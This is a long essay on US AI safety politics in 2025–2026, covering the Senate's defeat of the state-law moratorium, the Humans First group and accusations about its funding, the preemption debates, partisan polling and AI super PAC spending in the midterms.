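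Republican senators decided the outcome, because their party had enough votes to pass the bill without any Democrats. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin rebelled against the moratorium. Ted Cruz of Texas, who strongly backed it, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have cut it to five years and added some exemptions. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

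That count exaggerates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group that favours safeguards, told Woolf that by then everyone had realised the moratorium lacked the votes to pass, so its supporters had little reason to vote for it. The contest had been over the votes of a handful of Republicans.

AI safety groups opposed the moratorium and can claim some part in the campaign against it, but it is hard to show that they changed the result. Woolf credits Bannon and others with the pressure on Blackburn. The politicians he quotes talked about children, states' rights and unaccountable technology companies, and none mentioned extinction or loss of control. The vote is good evidence that populists can block a bill that the AI safety community also opposes, but weaker evidence about whether they would help pass one.

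The victory was also insecure. In August, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology interests pledged $200 million to two new super PACs (political committees that can raise unlimited sums) to oppose politicians sceptical of AI. In December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. An article republished by the Institute for Family Studies described how the prospect of such an order had provoked hard-right podcasters who rarely criticise Trump.

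### Who runs and pays for Humans First

The most ambitious attempt to organise these conservatives is Humans First. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, it grew out of talks in the summer of 2025 between Allen and two directors of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does technical and policy research. Allen has never believed that AI will cause collective ruin, but he thought the warnings, even if exaggerated, were compelling enough to build a movement on.

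Oliver Zhang, a CAIS director, and a colleague incorporated Humans First in January 2026. It launched in March as a nonpartisan group with a left coalition and a right one, and toured the country. In its listing for a meeting in a New York church, Humans First complained that the conversation about AI had taken place only in San Francisco and Washington, and promised to discuss families, jobs and communities. It listed protecting children as the first topic for another event, *The People's AI Townhall*. Spitfire News reported that the group held town halls in four Florida cities within a week and pressed for a state bill on children's chatbot companions.

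Amy Kremer led the right coalition. She was a founder of the Tea Party movement and had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. CAIS staff had asked Steinhauser, among others, who might lead the conservative side, and he recommended her. In April Humans First dropped its left coalition, which began to form a separate organisation, and became a conservative group with Kremer as chair. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Transformer's reporting suggests that attacks from the tech right also played a large part in the change. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group.

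CAIS gave Humans First a loan to get started. Kremer would not tell Transformer the amount but said the group had not yet repaid it. Humans First did not answer a question about other funders. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

### The charge of infiltration

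Sacks had been making a broader version of the accusation before Humans First existed. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruists, according to Roytburg (2025) in Fortune. In 2026 he called Humans First a "censorship power play" as he shared an essay by the writer Jordan Schachtel. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel argues that effective altruists could not sell regulation to conservatives under their own name, so they built "a vehicle that didn't look like it came from them". The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, similarly claimed that the wider movement had hired a few Republican lobbyists as cover while its donors, staff and policies stayed overwhelmingly Democratic.

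Kremer denied the charge, telling the Washington Examiner that she had never taken money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, that he had not funded CAIS for several years, and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined. She said elsewhere that she had not heard of effective altruism until recently. On the EA Forum, Miller called the charge a misrepresentation and urged effective altruists to fight back. One commenter advised winning over fair-minded outsiders such as Ball, whose defence would count for more.

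The critics are largely right about where Humans First came from. Staff at an AI safety nonprofit planned it, incorporated it, lent it money and looked for a conservative to lead half of it. Kremer may be right that she took no money from Moskovitz, but her denial does not cover the unpaid loan from an organisation he had helped to fund. The group also overlaps with effective altruism, since Miller, who defended it, belongs to both.

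The anger may still be real. Transformer found more than 30 people standing in heavy rain and wildfire smoke at a Humans First protest against a data centre in New Jersey. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name, and the group had not recruited them. Local residents had already organised against the data centre, so an infiltrator would have had very little to do.

More money is coming from similar sources, though more openly. In July 2026 Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic helps to fund, announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This funding will make the accusation easier to repeat, whatever the project does.

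### The letter to Trump

On 18 May 2026, Humans First published an open letter from more than 60 of Trump's supporters. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reported that the signatories wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier AI models before companies could deploy them. They compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft, and mentioned bioweapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also praised the president's leadership and accused "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public.

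Bannon, Kremer and Steinhauser signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that Toscano and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute did too, and Gizmodo found that many of the others were pastors. The signatories were in substance asking for a strict AI safety policy, which went further than Ball would support and further than most of the officials talking to AE Studio had suggested.

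The White House was already preparing a much weaker order on testing. It would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for checks by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the text in response to Claude Mythos, so the letter did not prompt it. Trump postponed the order indefinitely on 21 May, when executives were already travelling to the signing ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes last-minute calls from Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, and from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

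The next day the Future of Life Institute released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. Three phone calls had had more influence than 60 signatures and a large majority in the polls.

Trump later signed a pared-back version of the postponed order, which Kremer called a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. Her group had asked for mandatory approval, but the arrangement was voluntary. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that in September more than two dozen organisations from left and right were still asking the White House to publish its voluntary security framework.

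### From frontier models to data centres

By then Humans First had taken up an easier cause, opposition to data centers. In August Kremer announced a national bus tour, the "Data Center Revolt", and complained that Big Tech was making local communities pay for its infrastructure, according to Parks (2026), in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*. The route ran through important midterm states, and Talcott (2026), in *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, expected the tour to cause trouble for Republican candidates in close races. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported that in October the group published an "America First AI Policy", whose proposals included export controls and visa restrictions.

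Hammond also supports export controls. Visa restrictions are part of an older dispute on the right over Silicon Valley's foreign workers, and could keep out safety researchers too. Opposition to data centres might slow AI development if enough towns refused them, which would please advocates of a pause. But a company could also build elsewhere, or agree to pay for its own power lines, and train the same model.

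## The case against tying AI safety to either party

Humans First set out to make conservatives care about advanced AI, but within six months of its launch it was touring the country to campaign against data centres. Anton Leicht had warned in 2025, before the group existed, that a popular movement would drift from its original aim in this way. He also warned advocates against courting whichever party held power. Others in the AI safety community have drawn a similar conclusion from how Americans became divided over climate change.

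### How a movement escapes its founders

Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that because nobody yet knows which laws would make advanced AI safe, advocates have to keep changing what they ask for. A small group of experts can do that, but a shared demand holds a mass movement together, and its members may treat a change of plan as a betrayal. He wrote that if campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would already have been unworkable.

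Progress in reducing extinction risk is also hard to measure, whereas road safety campaigners could count deaths, and could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without losing sight of their purpose. Some apparent victories, such as a company keeping its best models for internal use instead of releasing them, might even make things worse. Leicht expected the movement to become dominated by the feelings that brought people into it, about jobs, the environment or big companies.

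Leicht also worried that organising the populist right would make existing public support count for less. Politicians pay attention to angry callers because they assume many other voters agree. He thought this was why popular opposition had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and that the calls would have carried less weight if safety groups had been organising the populist right beforehand. He preferred narrow organisations that speak for a real constituency, such as Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

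Humans First supports much of this argument, since it turned to data centres and visas and its origins gave the tech right material for attacks. Evidence of the wider damage is harder to find. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. These results don't refute Leicht, because ballot measures bypass the officials he was worried about, but a politician would struggle to attribute 40 defeats to a few donors.

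### The price of sounding Republican

After Trump's re-election, many groups that had written for the Biden administration began adding a few lines about beating China. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht thought some of them were sincere and that officials would notice the rest were not. He mentioned groups that called a project "America First" just because it took place in the United States. A group that tries this and fails to convince officials loses its standing as a fairly neutral expert, which Leicht thought would be especially useful if some shock made officials look for advice. When Claude Mythos caused such a shock in 2026, Trump listened to Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, so neutral expertise may be worth less than Leicht hoped.

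AE Studio warned against feigned allegiance, which implied that sincerity would largely solve the problem. Leicht thought even a sincere alliance would alienate Democrats, because Republicans would only believe in one that involved real commitments, and those commitments would put Democrats off. In 2025 Democrats were looking for a technology policy that contrasted with JD Vance's and Elon Musk's. The more they associated AI safety with Republican rhetoric, the more likely they were to take the opposite position. Leicht thought the most likely outcome was also the worst one, in which advocates failed to change Republican policy but sounded right-wing enough for Democrats to reject them too.

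Borrowed slogans can also help policies that the people repeating them oppose. The Trump administration talked about winning the AI race when it scrapped Biden's limits on chip exports and opened the way for large sales to the Middle East. Most people working on frontier AI policy disliked that decision, but they had also spent months talking about winning the AI race.

Leicht thought advocates should still work with Republicans wherever they really agreed, for example on Chinese competition or the effect of AI on American workers. People working on treaties with China, or on close oversight of AI companies, had much less to offer the administration. He advised them to remain independent experts or to help shape the Democrats' platform. Working on the platform would also tie them to a party, and the same polarisation could hurt them when Republicans govern.

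### The climate analogy

Some advocates hope that a universal message will keep AI safety out of party politics, since hardly anyone wants to die. A writer on LessWrong replied that the climate campaigners' message of saving the planet for everyone's children was at least as universal, and Americans divided over it anyway. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a lot of money making the cause look left-wing. The remedies also resembled policies the left already wanted, such as regulation and international agreements. Activists then made the industries' work easier by taking positions on many other causes, so a sceptical Republican could conclude that supporting climate policy meant supporting those causes too.

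AI safety has the same weaknesses. Its proposals threaten some of the world's richest companies, and many involve regulation or treaties. The LessWrong writer concluded that bipartisan support is unstable because opponents gain by breaking it, so advocates have to keep maintaining it. They need champions in both parties and arguments that appeal to each. They should also stop commenting on unrelated politics, because it can lead people to doubt their warnings about AI.

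A commenter found this history too simple, noting that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate change. The commenter guessed that AI would divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

An EA Forum post uses work by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones to explain how an issue becomes partisan. At first, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles the issue in technical terms, and policy changes slowly. Then a scandal, a disaster or a new moral framing draws in the parties, and policy can change greatly. The post gives the example of gun control, which became far more partisan after the National Rifle Association shifted its focus at a 1977 convention from hunting and marksmanship towards the right to bear arms.

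The author's model of success is the response to ozone depletion, where the evidence was clear and industry helped design the solution. The author suggests that AI companies could report incidents to a confidential database, as aviation workers do. Experts could brief both parties every year and hold forums with ordinary citizens before politicians take sides. AI safety groups would neither merge with the AI ethics field nor feud with it. The author admits having no expertise in politicisation. The proposals about shared evidence are still useful, but it is too late for experts to settle the issue before politicians notice it.

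A simpler safeguard would be for AI safety groups to endorse only bills with sponsors from both parties. This need not limit them much in Congress. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) described a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment. Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced another bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Lieu's office, it would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

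The rule does not test whether a bill is good. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) covered the CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz. The bill would give parents more control over children's chatbots and has little to do with catastrophic risk. In a state that one party dominates, the rule would also let the minority party block endorsements even when a bill could pass without its votes.

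### Objections from the left

A critic on the EA Forum argued that effective altruism rests on liberal values, such as caring about distant strangers as much as neighbours, so efforts to welcome conservatives rarely attract ordinary Trump voters. The critic said these efforts instead attract unusual ones, including people preoccupied with race and IQ, whose presence puts off many others. The critic would welcome disagreement about economics but would not compromise on progressive values.

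This objection is about who joins the community, so it is a weak argument against briefing a senator's staff. It applies better to an alliance with Humans First, whose chair helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol. Such an alliance may bring in pastors and Tea Party activists but make it harder to work with the left.

Others think the left is the better ally because it worries more about power. One LessWrong commenter expected AI to make a few people powerful enough to rule as dictators before it killed everyone. If so, alignment research could make things worse by giving those people obedient systems, and so could laws that reserve advanced AI for a few companies. The commenter also thought a more left-wing community would have been warier of the profit motive, and that fewer of its members would have joined AI companies.

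The main reply on the forum was that much of the left considers AI a scam. People who think the technology doesn't work have little reason to prepare for the dangers of highly capable AI. Bernie Sanders is a prominent exception. Some on the right also fear concentrated power, as Bannon's complaints about Silicon Valley show.

Defenders of outreach also argue that ignoring the governing party has a partisan effect. If safety groups speak only to Democrats, Republicans will see AI safety as a Democratic cause, and officials will hear about it mainly from AI companies. This is a good reason to keep talking to both parties, but not to adopt the programme of whichever one is in office.

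### The preemption bargain

After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Dean Ball proposed a trade in which the industry would get a federal law overriding some state AI laws and safety advocates would get federal rules for the most advanced models. According to Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, one of Ball's main offers was to write SB 53, California's disclosure law, into federal law. Leicht supported the idea but thought it offered safety advocates too little, because safety groups did not expect to lose SB 53. He wanted at least some light testing before release, or basic rules for the companies that build these models.

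Leicht wanted an agreement before the midterms because he thought that they would make everything more partisan and that both sides of the old argument were about to lose influence. Voters were starting to care about AI, but mainly about jobs and children. Unions and child safety groups had gladly joined a campaign against a moratorium that threatened laws each group valued, but they had no similar reason to fight for rules on frontier models. Sponsors of a bill about children could drop a clause about catastrophic risk to win one more vote. Leicht also feared Leading the Future, a super PAC network that had started with about $100 million and could warn congressional offices to stop meeting safety groups.

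The trade looked much worse to the safety groups' allies. A child safety group would give up state laws that protect children in exchange for a federal law about something else. A populist would be helping technology companies take power from the states. Leicht knew that even considering this would hurt safety groups, so he advised them to negotiate quietly until a deal was close. This advice is hard to reconcile with his warnings about credibility, because an ally who discovered the talks would have good reason not to trust them again.

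Republicans meanwhile kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a new attempt in November 2025, and Trump signed his order against such laws the following month. The Markup (2025), in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, judged California the hardest hit because it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016.

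In June 2026, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte presented a draft closer to Ball's trade, called the Great American AI Act. According to Leicht, in *The Flood*, the nearly 300-page draft would turn the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal ones, make them easier to enforce, and give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on testing advanced models. In return, it would override many state laws on AI development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the override would last three years, compared with ten in the original moratorium.

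The draft had sponsors from both parties, but prominent safety groups still fought it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht says the advertisements left out the draft's effect on safety and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one of them ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He understood the groups' reasoning. They expected to get better terms as public concern rose, and most of their allies would never have accepted preemption. But he worried that the next politician who cares about catastrophic risk and disagrees with the unions will now expect attack advertisements for proposing a compromise.

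By December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal move towards preemption since Trump's order, arguing that only Congress could preempt state law. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard. The safety groups probably lost little by refusing the June draft, since Leicht himself doubted that it could have passed.

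### Whether voters are dividing by party

Voters in both parties still share the worry that AI is moving too fast. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64% of all adults thought the same. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, added that few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. In an NBC survey of 1,000 registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026) in March, 33% thought both parties were inadequate.

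The parties differ more about what AI will do and whom to trust with it. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on "government effectiveness and efficiency" over the next ten years. Among 519 Republicans, 32% expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of 646 Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had come to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans did. The likely reason is that Trump runs the government. If so, the answers could reverse again under a Democratic president, but they suggest that party loyalty has begun to influence opinion about AI policy.

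The parties' disagreement over working with other countries could matter more. In May, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats told Fox News that protecting the public interest should be a priority. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead.

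This looks similar to the split between nationalists and internationalists that the LessWrong commenter guessed at. Domestic testing could still appeal to both parties' voters, but a treaty would start with a partisan disadvantage. Advocates who keep telling Republicans that America must beat China are likely to increase that disadvantage.

### The midterms and the money

In 2025 Leicht called a Republican defeat in the midterms "not unlikely", and the Republicans went on to lose heavily. The Associated Press reported the House result on 22 November in *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). The Democrats also gained nine Senate seats, leaving the Republicans with 44. Anyone who had changed their whole approach to suit a Republican Congress had one to work with for only two years.

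Republicans will still matter because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats and the two independents who sit with them will have 56 senators. Trump can also veto bills until January 2029, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him in September as still opposed to regulation. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Safety advocates therefore need some conservative support even after a Democratic landslide, though they can concentrate on conservatives who already distrust the industry.

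Campaign money did not give either side of the AI dispute a clear win. Stan puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two main networks were Public First and Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and preemption and also has an arm for each party. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries. A few days before the election, he found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

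Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", although super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent over $4 million supporting her.

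Public First also backed candidates who lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists $960,000 spent for Rhett Marques in an Alabama Republican primary, before he lost the general election. The network did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent who lost to a Democrat. Republicans were losing almost everywhere that year, so these results are weak evidence of whether AI money helps or hurts a candidate. But Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, and it looks less frightening than it did when Leicht urged safety groups to make a deal.

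In *The Flood*, Leicht wrote that the spending had already led party leaders to encourage members of Congress to take no position on AI. He expected much more money to arrive as employees of AI companies grew rich, and wanted donors to spread it among many independent groups. A conservative group could talk to Republicans and a pro-technology group to moderates, each with its own views on everything except the need for AI safety. This resembles AE Studio's request for genuine conservatives, but extends it to every other faction. Leicht accepts that donors would have to give up control over what these groups did, because groups with the same few funders and the same tactics would invite the accusation that Humans First faced.
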